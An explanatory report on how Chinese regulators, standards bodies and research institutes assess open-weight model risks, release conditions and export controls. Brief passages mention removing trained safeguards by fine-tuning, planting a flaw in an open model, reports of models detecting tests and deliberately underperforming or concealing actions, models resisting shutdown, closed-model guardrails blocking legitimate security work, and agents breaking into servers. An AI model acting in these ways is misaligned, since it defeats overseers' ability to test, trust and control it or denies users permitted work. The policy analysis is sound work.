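# How Chinese institutions assess the risks of open-weight AI models

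## Open weights and the Chinese bodies that judge them

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have become leading publishers of these models. The Chinese state encourages open-weight models, but some of its agencies also warn that criminals can misuse them. How seriously to take either message depends on what others gain when a model is published, and on which body is speaking and what authority it has.

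### What a download hands over

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine a model's output in response to an input. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have between 0.6 billion and 235 billion weights, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion. Training, the search for good values for the weights, is slow and expensive. Anyone who gets a copy of the finished file has the result without paying for the training.

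Most people use a model without downloading it. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), and the model runs on the provider's computers. The provider can log or refuse each request, close the account or replace the model overnight. People who download a model run it on machines they choose, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. They can also modify the model and, where the licence allows, redistribute it. The licences for DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 permit broad use, modification and redistribution. Shivam (2026) cautions in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that open weights do not always come with the training data or unrestricted rights. A licence also only restrains people who intend to follow it. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber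 capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers like open-weight systems because they can run them locally and configure them.

The most capable open-weight models are free to copy but can be expensive to run. They can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to work at full capacity, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, while models of about one billion parameters fit on a smartphone. The people best placed to misuse the most capable models therefore have money or access to somebody else's machines.

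Releasing a model's weights is, for practical purposes, permanent. A developer that regrets a release can delete its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but copies on other people's disks keep working. A government can block further releases, but it cannot recall those copies either. Developers do not know where the copies are, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that no central source of data shows how far open models have spread. By their figures, models derived from Chinese ones made up 63% of all new fine-tuned or derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025. A flaw in a popular base model can thus spread to files with other names and owners, which this report calls defect propagation. A corrected version helps only the users who switch to it. The export controls that China drafted in October 2026 exclude technology already public through open-source release,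 according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

### Fine-tuning and safeguards

During training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the finished weights, using a much smaller set of examples, often a few thousand. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, and a fraudster might do it with scam messages.

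The cost can be very low because the downloader need not adjust all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, a common method, keeps the original weights frozen. For example, a matrix W of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. The method replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only B and A, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many as W. The product BA has the same dimensions as W and can shift the model's behaviour a good deal.

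Developers train some safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use, into the model itself. For example, they reward it for refusing to help with a nerve agent until the weights encode the refusal. Downloaded copies therefore include these safeguards. Webster observes that Chinese models also carry some political discipline in their weights at release. But further training can weaken both the safeguards and the political discipline, and once the weights are published, whoever downloads them decides what further training to do.

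Other safeguards run on the provider's computers and are not part of the model file. One filter checks prompts before they reach the model, another checks the answers, and staff watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. In a risk policy published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek acknowledges that these safeguards do not ship with the weights. The Yicai reporter 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company assesses open release separately from its website and API, and that every model it plans to publish must therefore be tested without the service-side guardrails. A good safety result for a hosted chatbot does not show that the downloaded copy of the same model is safe.

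Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, which Webster mentions among the options for biological and chemical risks. This should survive release better than a refusal does, because the downloader would have to supply the missing knowledge rather than just unlock it, but how much better would have to be tested.

### Two words that English splits

Chinese documents rarely distinguish open weights from open source. Both are usually called *kaiyuan* (开源), the ordinary translation of "open source", which in software means publishing the code. A Chinese policy brief, *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次” 应借助开源顺势推动AI 普惠化平权化发展* (2025), explains that this meaning fits AI badly because a model's behaviour also depends on its training data and weights. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, an international body that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published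 a definition for AI that requires complete code, public parameters and transparency about the training data. Few developers release that much. Meinhardt and colleagues list weights, architecture and code as open for the four Chinese model families they profile.

Webster traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to the state's 2017 AI development plan, where it referred to shared technology in general. When China's leader Xi Jinping used the phrase again in July 2026, it clearly included open weights but still meant more than that. So an official who praises *kaiyuan* may be thinking of operating systems or shared research code, and such praise does not approve the release of any particular model.

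*Anquan* (安全) causes the opposite problem, because Mandarin generally uses this one word where English has two. AI researchers writing in English tend to use "safety" for harm from a system that misbehaves and "security" for harm from an attacker. *Anquan* covers both, as well as national security. It appears in the Chinese title of the AI Safety Governance Framework, where the official English version has "safety", and in the name of the committee that issued the framework, where the English has "cybersecurity". A Chinese text that calls for *anquan* in open models could be about models that escape human control, hackers or forbidden political content. Readers have to infer the meaning from the context, which is sometimes ambiguous.

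### Who can do what

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC can issue binding rules and enforce them against companies. It oversees National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, which deals with cyberattacks and other threats to networks. The two organisations jointly released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, with guidance from the CAC. The framework contains what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative discussion of the risks of open weights.

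The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The ministry has regularly added to the catalogue since 2001, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), and in recent years the additions have mostly concerned the processing of rare earths, magnets and battery materials. MOFCOM becomes involved with a model when its technology is exported, while the CAC oversees what the model tells users in China.

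Other institutions have expertise but cannot order a company to withhold a model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, studies the sector and advises officials. University research centres, which are usually less close to government, also write policy proposals. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that builds its own models, tests models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and its results may influence regulators.

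These groups overlap. Framework 2.0's acknowledgments list government-adjacent technical organisations, research laboratories, universities and companies, including Huawei and Alibaba. Alibaba publishes some of the most downloaded open models in the world, so it has a direct commercial interest in open release, yet it contributed to the document that warns about it. The warning may reflect a fairly broad consensus, or industry may have had a chance to soften it, and the list of names is not enough to tell which.

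### Which documents bind anyone

English-language reports often attribute a statement to "China" when a committee, an institute or a single professor wrote it. The kinds of document differ greatly in force and are listed below from strongest to weakest.

1. Laws, and the regulations and departmental rules made under them, bind everyone within their scope. The export catalogue belongs here: it rests on the Foreign Trade Law and on the regulations for technology trade, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out. Status still matters at this level. The law firm analysis Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) separates two parts of a single MOFCOM announcement of October 2026: the new catalogue entries are proposals, while a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect at once.

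2. National standards come next. Companies must meet a mandatory standard, whereas a recommended one is voluntary unless a rule or contract makes it a condition. In 2026 the national standards administration, 国家标准委 (2026), commissioned work on 29 mandatory standards, including basic security requirements for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). That is an instruction to drafters. Companies have nothing to comply with until the final text takes effect.

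3. Technical documents from a standards body give guidance. Framework 2.0 is one, and no company breaks the law by ignoring it. It does help to predict what comes later. TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to carry out the first framework four months after that framework appeared, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025.

4. Institute reports and policy briefs offer advice. The brief on DeepSeek quoted above, *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”*, sits on a MOFCOM web server, and a hasty reader could take it for the ministry's view. Its own wording is that of a recommendation: China should seize the trend towards open models and speed up their adoption. Hosting such advice does not commit the ministry to it.

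5. An individual scholar's article commits only its author. Wu (2025), in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, presents DeepSeek's open release as a practice worth learning from. Wu works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and published the article in the academy's own bulletin, but that does not make it the academy's position.

Relying on a single scholar can give a misleading picture of China's position. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote an explainer of Framework 2.0 that names its treatment of extreme risks as one of the most important changes. Read alone, the explainer would suggest that the government is preoccupied with catastrophe, while quoting only Wu would suggest that China is at ease with open models. Sheehan and Singer find such explainers useful for seeing how influential scholars read the document, but call them "not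 a perfect proxy" for how officials will apply it.

Beijing may still influence companies without binding rules. Webster is certain that it could stop a company from releasing weights "whether through legal or other means", and the other means leave few public traces. Companies may also act before a rule binds them. Ding and Anderson report that after MOFCOM published its draft, Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen series without downloadable weights. The timing suggests a response to the draft, but Alibaba may have had commercial reasons. It sells cloud services, and it had already withheld the weights of a top model earlier in 2026, which Webster thinks was probably for business reasons.

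### Timeline, September 2024 to December 2026

- September 2024: TC260 releases the first AI Safety Governance Framework.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek publishes the weights of its reasoning model R1.
- January 2025: TC260 circulates its draft map of AI safety standards.
- July 2025: China's Global AI Governance Action Plan promotes open-source AI across borders.
- September 2025: TC260 and CNCERT/CC release Framework 2.0, with its warning about open models.
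- September 2025: ten days later, TC260 invites organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.
- July 2026: Xi Jinping calls for both "open source and openness" and stronger risk awareness.
- 16 October 2026: MOFCOM and the science ministry publish draft export controls that cover advanced AI models.
- Early November 2026: China's economic planning agency says that it is speeding up new AI safety standards.
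- 15 November 2026: the period for public comment on the export draft ends.
- 3 December 2026: DeepSeek publishes its risk policy, with release conditions for its strongest models.
- 3 December 2026: Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still describe the export catalogue changes as proposals.

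## The Framework's warning about malicious training

Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty AI risks and mentions open models briefly in several chapters.

The first is in the preface, where, according to China Daily, the drafters explain that AI had advanced "beyond expectation" since the first version. Their examples include reasoning models and the open release of small but effective models, which made AI systems much easier to deploy.

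In its discussion of risks, the Framework warns that open-source foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) will make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", in the official English quoted by Sheehan and Singer. It also warns that defects in such a model can spread downstream and worsen as they spread. The Framework proposes one technical countermeasure against these risks, stronger "assessment of security flaws propagation" from foundation models and open-source models. The sentence proposing it does not name who should do the assessing.

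The Framework's word "easier" does not imply that criminals have trained many such models or that they could not manage without open weights. A rich enough gang could train a model from scratch, and a patient one could try to trick a hosted chatbot into helping. The added risk depends on how much worse those alternatives are. They may be nearly as good for a scam writer, since any chatbot will draft a polite email about an unpaid invoice. A private copy without refusals is much more useful to someone who needs thousands of answers that every provider would refuse.

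### How malicious training works

Malicious training starts with an ordinary download that requires no special access. At that point, a malicious user looks the same as a student or a start-up. They then collect examples of the behaviour they want and fine-tune the model on them.

Fine-tuning that rewards compliance can weaken a model's trained refusals while leaving its ability in chemistry or programming almost intact. People can do this without understanding how the developer built the safeguard.

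At the last step, when someone uses the model, a provider that hosts it can notice when a customer misuses it and ban the account. Someone running a downloaded model has no account to ban. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

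Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". That is roughly right for a determined and competent attacker but too strong for everyone else, because most people who download a model never retrain it, and a refusal will still stop some of those who ask for something harmful on impulse. The effort needed to remove safeguards differs between models and has to be measured by testing.

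Further training can unlock what the model already knows and also teach it something new, such as how staff at a particular bank's call centre talk to customers. Developers have almost no influence over what the model newly learns, because the criminal supplies the training material.

The phrase "malicious model" is also a little ambiguous. It most obviously means a tool that criminals keep for themselves, but it could cover a model in which a criminal plants a hidden fault before uploading it under a harmless name for others to install. In that case the people who run the model are the victims, and the harm comes by the second route the Framework describes.

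### Defect propagation and insecure deployment

Suppose a popular base model often writes database code with a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands. One company fine-tunes the model to improve its Portuguese. A second shrinks that version to fit on a phone, and a third uses the smaller version to build an accounting assistant. None of them trains the model on database security, so their work doesn't correct the flaw. The accountants who use the final product may never have heard of the base model.

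This example illustrates the Framework's point about amplification. An attacker who finds the vulnerability in one product can try it on every other product built from the same original model. Repair is much slower than attack. If the original developer publishes a corrected model, the first company has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version, then the second has to shrink it again, and so on for each later product. If any company in this sequence has lost interest or gone out of business, the products that depend on its version don't get the correction.

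The flaw may be accidental or deliberate. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, planted a similar one in an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100.

Insecure software for running models is a third problem, often confused with these two. In March 2025, China's national network and information security notification centre issued an alert about Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models on one's own computers. Many Chinese organisations were then using it to install DeepSeek's models. With Ollama's default settings, a server connected to the internet could accept requests without a password, so strangers could use the model, steal data or delete files. The centre advised owners to restrict access, require authentication and install updates.

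The alert concerned insecure deployment, which can affect almost any server software. The model on an exposed server may have no defects and all its refusals intact, and the owner can secure the server in an afternoon. So the alert is poor evidence that Chinese authorities worry about malicious training, even though it concerned open-weight models and appeared six months before Framework 2.0. It does show that open release shifts security work to people who may not be good at it, because each organisation that runs its own copy also has to secure its own server.

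### What Framework 1.0 already contained

TC260 released the first version on 9 September 2024, four months before DeepSeek's R1. The introduction to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), in the edition by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, presents the framework as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal. The framework already warned that security flaws in a foundation model would pass to models that developers fine-tune from it, and it covered the criminal use of AI in general terms.

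| Subject | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a base model | Pass to the models fine-tuned from it | Pass on and grow worse, with open-source models named |
| Crime | Criminals use AI | Criminals also train "malicious models" from open ones |
| Weapons | AI could give malicious actors nuclear or biochemical knowledge | The same risk in more detail |
| Risk categories | Inherent and application risks | Adds derivative risks, such as job losses |
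| Grading | The idea only | Three factors and five levels |
| Safety guidelines | One set for each type of organisation | One set for each stage of a system's life |

English-language summaries differ on how many categories of risk the first version of the Framework, from 2024, contained. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts three. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* counts two and treats the third as the main addition of 2025. SESEC's count fits the layout of the first version. The confusion is understandable because the 2024 text did mention job losses and runaway AI, but it listed them under application risks.

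Sheehan and Singer's claim that Framework 2.0 was the first authoritative discussion of open-weight risks therefore needs a small qualification. It holds for malicious training, but the passage on inherited defects extends an older concern about all foundation models, whether or not their weights were published. Sheehan and Singer also list weapons among the new topics, whereas Geopolitechs finds the topic in the first version. The change between the versions was the drafters' attention to the publication of weights, which Sheehan and Singer attribute to how quickly Chinese developers had spread their open models.

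### Matching the risks to the countermeasures

Assessment, the one technical remedy for open models, suits defect propagation quite well. A bank can test a downloaded model for known weaknesses before building on it, and a laboratory can test the most popular base models for everyone's benefit. But the tests are weak. Digital Trends points out that few methods reliably detect whether someone has manipulated a model, because engineers cannot work out its behaviour from the weights as they often can from ordinary software. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has since acknowledged another obstacle, citing reports of models that recognised a test and then deliberately underperformed or concealed what they had done. A clean result therefore makes an inherited flaw less likely but does not rule it out.

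Assessing inherited flaws does very little about malicious training. Someone who retrains a model for crime wants the altered behaviour and has no reason to submit the model for assessment. An assessment could help only if it took place before release and covered what a competent person could do with the model after retraining it. "Flaws propagation" is an odd phrase for that question. A generous reader could take it to include safeguards that are too easy to remove, since every copy inherits that flaw, but a developer could just as well comply by checking for bugs. Chinese research institutes have proposed release conditions that address the question more directly.

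Framework 2.0 includes other countermeasures that bear on open models, such as having developers exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. This may be the document's most useful measure for open-weight models, because its effect persists after release. But Framework 2.0 itself warns that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and the model composes its answer from them. A model that never saw a dangerous paper in training can still explain one that a user supplies. Filtering the training data therefore protects best where the dangerous documents are hard to find.

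Many of the remaining technical measures depend on whoever runs the model. For example, the Framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, to guard against loss of human control. The provider of a hosted service can install such controls itself, but when the weights are on other people's machines, each operator would have to install them and choose to use them. Version rollback and activity logging, which Geopolitechs lists among more than thirty measures across a system's life cycle, have the same limit. They help a hospital that wants to use an open model responsibly, but a fraudster can leave them out.

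Sheehan and Singer call the Framework's technical mitigations for open-source risks "unsatisfying". Geopolitechs lists "open-source and supply chain security" among the Framework's governance measures, alongside legal frameworks, ethical reviews and shared risk databases. The response to open models therefore goes beyond one sentence about assessment. This does not contradict Sheehan and Singer, who were writing about technical mitigations.

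The governance measure also probably doesn't address malicious training. Chinese policy documents often use "supply chain security" to mean dependable access to chips and software. In Framework 1.0, the measure on supply chains called for releasing AI technology as open source to diversify the sources of supply. Framework 3.0's entry on supply-chain risk blames "certain countries" for using technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off. If the risk is losing access, open source helps reduce it. The heading in Framework 2.0 probably covers vulnerable software components too, but it would be a mistake to read it as a plan for stopping criminals from retraining models.

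Sheehan and Singer are right on the narrow question, but their verdict is if anything too lenient on malicious training, because the countermeasure they quote mostly addresses the other risk. CFG's *Beyond the binary* holds that neither existing regulations nor safeguards anywhere can contain the risks from models that others have retrained. If that is correct, the Framework's drafters had no good technical answer to adopt. They could still have recommended that developers test for misuse before release, or hold back some models.

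### Grading a model that anyone can download

Framework 2.0 also introduced a method for grading an AI system's risk based on its level of intelligence, the nature of its application and the scale of its use. SESEC translates the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report a formula for combining the factors. The drafters instead ask each sector's regulators to adapt the method to their field. Sheehan and Singer find the method "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

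A made-up case shows how the Framework treats open weights. A company trains a general-purpose model that writes working software and can plan a task in several steps. At first the company runs the model on its own computers as a booking assistant for a hotel chain. The model's intelligence is fairly high, but the application is harmless and the scale limited, so "moderate" would be a reasonable grade. Then a group of large hospitals starts using the same hosted model to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The model is no more intelligent than before, but patients' lives now depend on how it is applied, so the grade might rise to "major".

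Next, the company publishes the weights, and the hospitals switch to a downloaded copy. The copy is as intelligent as before and sorts the same patients at the same scale, so these three factors give it the same grade. The mode of release does not affect the grade for this user, even though the company can no longer see misuse, withdraw the model or push out a correction.

The published file itself is harder to grade, because it has no particular application and downloads are a poor measure of scale. One person may download a model ten times and never run it, while another uses a single copy to run a service with a million users. An assessor could give the file a low grade because it has no application, or could assume the worst plausible application and the widest plausible use, which would put nearly every capable open-weight model at "major" or above. The three factors do not settle which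 approach is right. Release can affect the grade through scale if the assessor counts potential users, but the factors do not require that.

Assigning the grading to sector regulators makes the omission worse. A health regulator can grade a hospital's system and a financial regulator can grade a bank's, but a base model on a download site belongs to no sector. A fraudster's retrained copy would receive a very high risk grade if a regulator saw it, but the fraudster will not submit it for grading.

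The method's focus on declared uses has some justification. Most AI systems do most of their harm or good in a particular use, and a rule that treated every copy of a popular model as dangerous would burden a hotel using it as much as a hospital. The method works less well for a model whose main danger lies in uses that nobody will declare. Assessors of such a model have to examine what it can do once its safeguards are removed and whether the developer can still intervene.

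Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 sought drafters for the grading standard, whose title SESEC gives as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. The word "Application" suggests that the standard, like the framework, will grade uses of AI rather than models.

The planned standard is easy to confuse with another TC260 document from the same fortnight. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that on 22 September 2025 the committee released practice guidelines for AI emergency response, which include a scheme for classifying and grading security incidents. Those grades apply after an incident, whereas the planned standard would help a regulator set precautions beforehand.

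### Framework 3.0

TC260 released a third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee prepared it under the guidance of the CAC, with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters. Much of the new material concerns agents and robots, including an appendix of about nine pages devoted to managing the risks of agents.

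The important change for open models is in a paragraph headed "unreliable safety mechanisms". TC260 warns there that someone may remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can update or repair every copy at once. This describes the problem more precisely than the phrase about criminals, because removable safeguards and copies that cannot be recalled make malicious training possible and inherited defects persistent. TC260 lists this warning among the inherent risks of the technology, so the concern does not depend on who downloads the model.

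The same paragraph also criticises closed models. Their manufacturers design the safety mechanisms alone, under rules that outsiders struggle to inspect. Users cannot adjust these mechanisms, which also handle context poorly. An incident reported by CBS News supports the complaint about context. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their guardrails misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. The company turned to open-weight models instead. The paragraph treats the safeguards of both kinds of model as unreliable, for different reasons, so it does not amount to an official case against open release.

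In the chapter on applications, TC260 warns that people can now use a capable model of either kind to carry out complex cyberattacks by giving it instructions in plain language, and may even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons.

The grading method still uses the same three factors and five levels. SESEC had already described the five levels in version 2.0, although a Korean-language OhmyNews article, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, presents them as an addition in version 3.0. TC260's statement of principles lists application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application, and ends the list with *deng* (等), roughly "and so on". That leaves room for a regulator to add the mode of release. The principles contain no instruction to do so, but the paragraph on unreliable safety mechanisms gives a good reason to.

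According to OhmyNews, American debate centres on how powerful a model is, while Chinese governance centres on what an AI system does. This contrast helps to explain the omission, but it is too neat, since "level of intelligence" is one of the Chinese factors and TC260 devotes a special box to models that resist shutdown. It does fit the grading method, in which the grade applies to the system in use and the model's abilities are one consideration among several.

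The Framework was released during cybersecurity week, as versions 1.0 and 2.0 were. That schedule explains the timing well enough, although the meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump later that month might suggest a foreign audience. Sheehan and Singer considered whether Framework 2.0 was aimed mainly at a foreign or a domestic audience. TC260 had linked the project to the Global AI Governance Initiative and issued both versions in English as well as Chinese, which pointed to a foreign audience. But it launched version 2.0 at a domestic event when the United Nations General Assembly was a week away, and the first framework had already led to Chinese standards. They concluded that the main audience was domestic. If so, the warning about open models is meant to prompt action by China's own standards bodies, ministries and developers.

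## Release conditions proposed by research institutes

TC260's frameworks describe the risks of open-weight models but do not specify when a developer should withhold one. Researchers at Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety, have proposed conditions for release. Their proposals are advisory and differ on whether to restrict models, developers or exports.

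### Xiao Qian on capability and openness

*非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* is a collection of six essays about terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors who misuse AI. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published it in March 2026, after talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. Each essay has a different author, and the authors disagree about open models.

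Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, thinks the argument over open and closed models has become too simple. She sets out the usual case against open weights, including the worry that the models spread faster than governments can write rules. But she adds that closed models concentrate power in a few large companies, and that people misuse them too. She concludes that the danger comes from the fast, uncontrolled spread of certain high-risk capabilities, not from openness itself.

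Part of her evidence is a December 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute. Its researchers questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and the models gave fairly accurate technical guidance. Llama 3.1 405B is open-weight, while ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet run only on their providers' services. A determined user could therefore have obtained the guidance even if Llama had been closed. But only the providers of the two closed models could tighten their safeguards for every user afterwards.

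Publishing the weights of a model with a dangerous capability is a form of uncontrolled spread, and Xiao's distinction makes little practical difference for such models. It matters much more for the many models without such a capability, which her approach would leave unrestricted.

Xiao recommends five measures:

1. Developers should decide on release by capability. They could publish models that offer general reasoning or programming help, but should restrict models with proven CBRN-related abilities or advanced skill at deception.
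2. Before publishing weights, companies should assess how people might misuse the model, test what non-experts could do with it, and invite outside specialists, for example in biosecurity.
3. Access should widen in stages, from research use to limited access and then to broader release. Licences can prohibit high-risk uses, and developers can delay the weights until safety research has matured.
4. Because nobody can fully control an open model at its source, cloud companies and platforms should add controls of their own, such as monitoring, limits on high-risk applications, and watermarks.
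5. Countries should work out shared norms on which capabilities need special caution.

The first measure is hard to apply. Xiao wants developers to ask which capabilities they can publish and which need extra control, but in practice they have to decide about the whole model, because its capabilities all come in one file. A model that can find bugs in a company's own software can also find them in somebody else's. A developer can leave some material out of the training data or publish a weaker model, but cannot publish a model's programming ability while withholding its hacking ability.

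Xiao also gives no threshold for a proven CBRN-related ability. Judging by the RAND tests, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, might already meet her description. She says only that such guidance could in theory lower the knowledge barrier to a biological weapon. Her rule would restrict many models that are already public if read strictly, but might restrict none if read loosely.

### Leaked weights and staged access

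One leak can end staged access. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in early 2023, and copies were circulating publicly about a week later. The risk grows with the number of people who hold the weights. If 50 research groups each have an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. With five groups, it is about 5%.

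This is a good objection to sharing the weights early, but a much weaker one to staged access in general, because the developer can run the early stages on its own computers. Most testers can work through an API, and the few who need to inspect the weights can do so on the developer's premises. Someone could still steal the weights, as with any closed model. During these stages, the developer learns what the model can do and can cancel the release if testers find something alarming.

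Licence terms do little to stop someone who steals the weights. Controls at cloud companies work better, at least for the largest models, because most thieves would have to rent the hardware. Staged release protects only until the last stage, when the developer publishes the weights.

Rival developers are a harder problem than leaks, because delaying a release by six months achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model a week into the delay. Xiao's fifth measure is meant to address this, and two of the other CISS authors propose measures that go beyond shared norms.

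### Treaties, export controls and continuing duties

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, proposes binding international agreements that would set minimum standards for algorithmic transparency and for the safety review of open-source models, but he does not say what a model would have to do to pass the review. He cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, as a precedent. He also wants regular assessments and a fund to support participating countries.

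The fund is probably the most useful part of the analogy, since many countries could not afford to test models on their own. The rest fits less well. The ozone treaty worked by shutting down production, after which supplies of the chemicals ran low. Any copy of a published model can be copied again, so a treaty on open models would have to rely almost entirely on measures taken before release.

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at CISS, argues that built-in guardrails and lists of prohibited uses are not enough. He says governments should require their own companies, institutes and open-source communities to keep supervising the models they publish.

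Nobody could literally carry out that duty for copies on other people's machines. A developer could meet a narrower duty by looking for altered versions of the model on the main download sites, warning users about flaws, publishing corrected weights and keeping a team to answer reports of misuse. These measures would not stop a criminal who already has a copy, but they would help companies that build products on the model, so they address defect propagation better than malicious training.

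Sun also wants to place highly capable models and key equipment under multilateral export controls. He concedes that existing American controls mostly serve technological competition, but thinks they still help somewhat to keep unidentified users away from powerful models. He says cloud companies should check the background of customers who train large models. These checks could easily miss malicious training because it needs little computing power. Export controls cannot restrict models that are already public, and MOFCOM's draft of October 2026 does not cover them.

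Two other contributors are wary of this approach. One of them, Qi Haotian of Peking University, argues that governments should strengthen institutions, regulatory coordination and technical safeguards rather than broadly limit the spread of capabilities. He thinks the worst risks come from several factors combined. For example, an AI tool for biological design becomes highly dangerous only where laboratory oversight is also weak, materials can cross borders, and practical know-how circulates online. If so, a government can reduce the danger by supervising laboratories and suppliers, without restricting the model. He is also very concerned that broad limits might hold back poorer countries.

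Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher, compares AI with nuclear weapons and finds that nuclear controls would be hard to copy for AI. States could guard nuclear material because it was scarce and difficult to make, but AI models are commercial goods that anyone can duplicate. Zheng favours multilateral rules against the most dangerous uses of AI rather than traditional controls on technology.

Sun wants controls on highly capable models, while Qi objects to broad controls. A rule covering only a few models with proven abilities in biological weapons or cyberattack might satisfy both. Such a rule would need to specify the level of ability at which controls apply, and none of the six essays proposes one.

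### Red lines and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have tried to set such limits for frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. They released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The current version, 2.0, is a separate document from TC260's Framework 2.0.

In the Shanghai framework, a red line marks an outcome its drafters consider unacceptable. A yellow line, set lower, is an early warning that the developer should strengthen safety and security measures. The idea goes back at least to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper behind the laboratory's principle that safety should advance at the same pace as capability. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need more rigorous assurance.

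The two lines create three zones: green, yellow and red. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs it with tests such as WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's first round of results, reported that no model had crossed a red line. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) issued version 1.5 of that report in February.

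Much of the Shanghai framework assumes that the developer can limit access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, released a companion framework for developers who give up those controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same red and yellow lines but recommends a wider margin of safety, with more conservative thresholds for taking extra precautions before releasing open weights than for a hosted model.

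A developer that accepts the same amount of harm from either kind of release needs a stricter limit for models it publishes than for models it hosts. Let H be the harm that people would do with a model in a year if nothing stopped them, and let s be the share of that harm that a provider's controls prevent. Hosting the model then leads to (1 − s)H of harm a year, while publishing it leads to close to H once users have removed its refusals. If a developer is willing to accept 10 units of harm a year and its controls prevent 80% of the harm, it could host a model with H as high as 50 but should not publish one with H above 10. The gap is smaller when the controls are poor, so a developer with a poorly controlled hosted service has less reason to treat the two kinds of release differently. The yearly figures also understate the difference, because the harm from published weights continues in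 later years.

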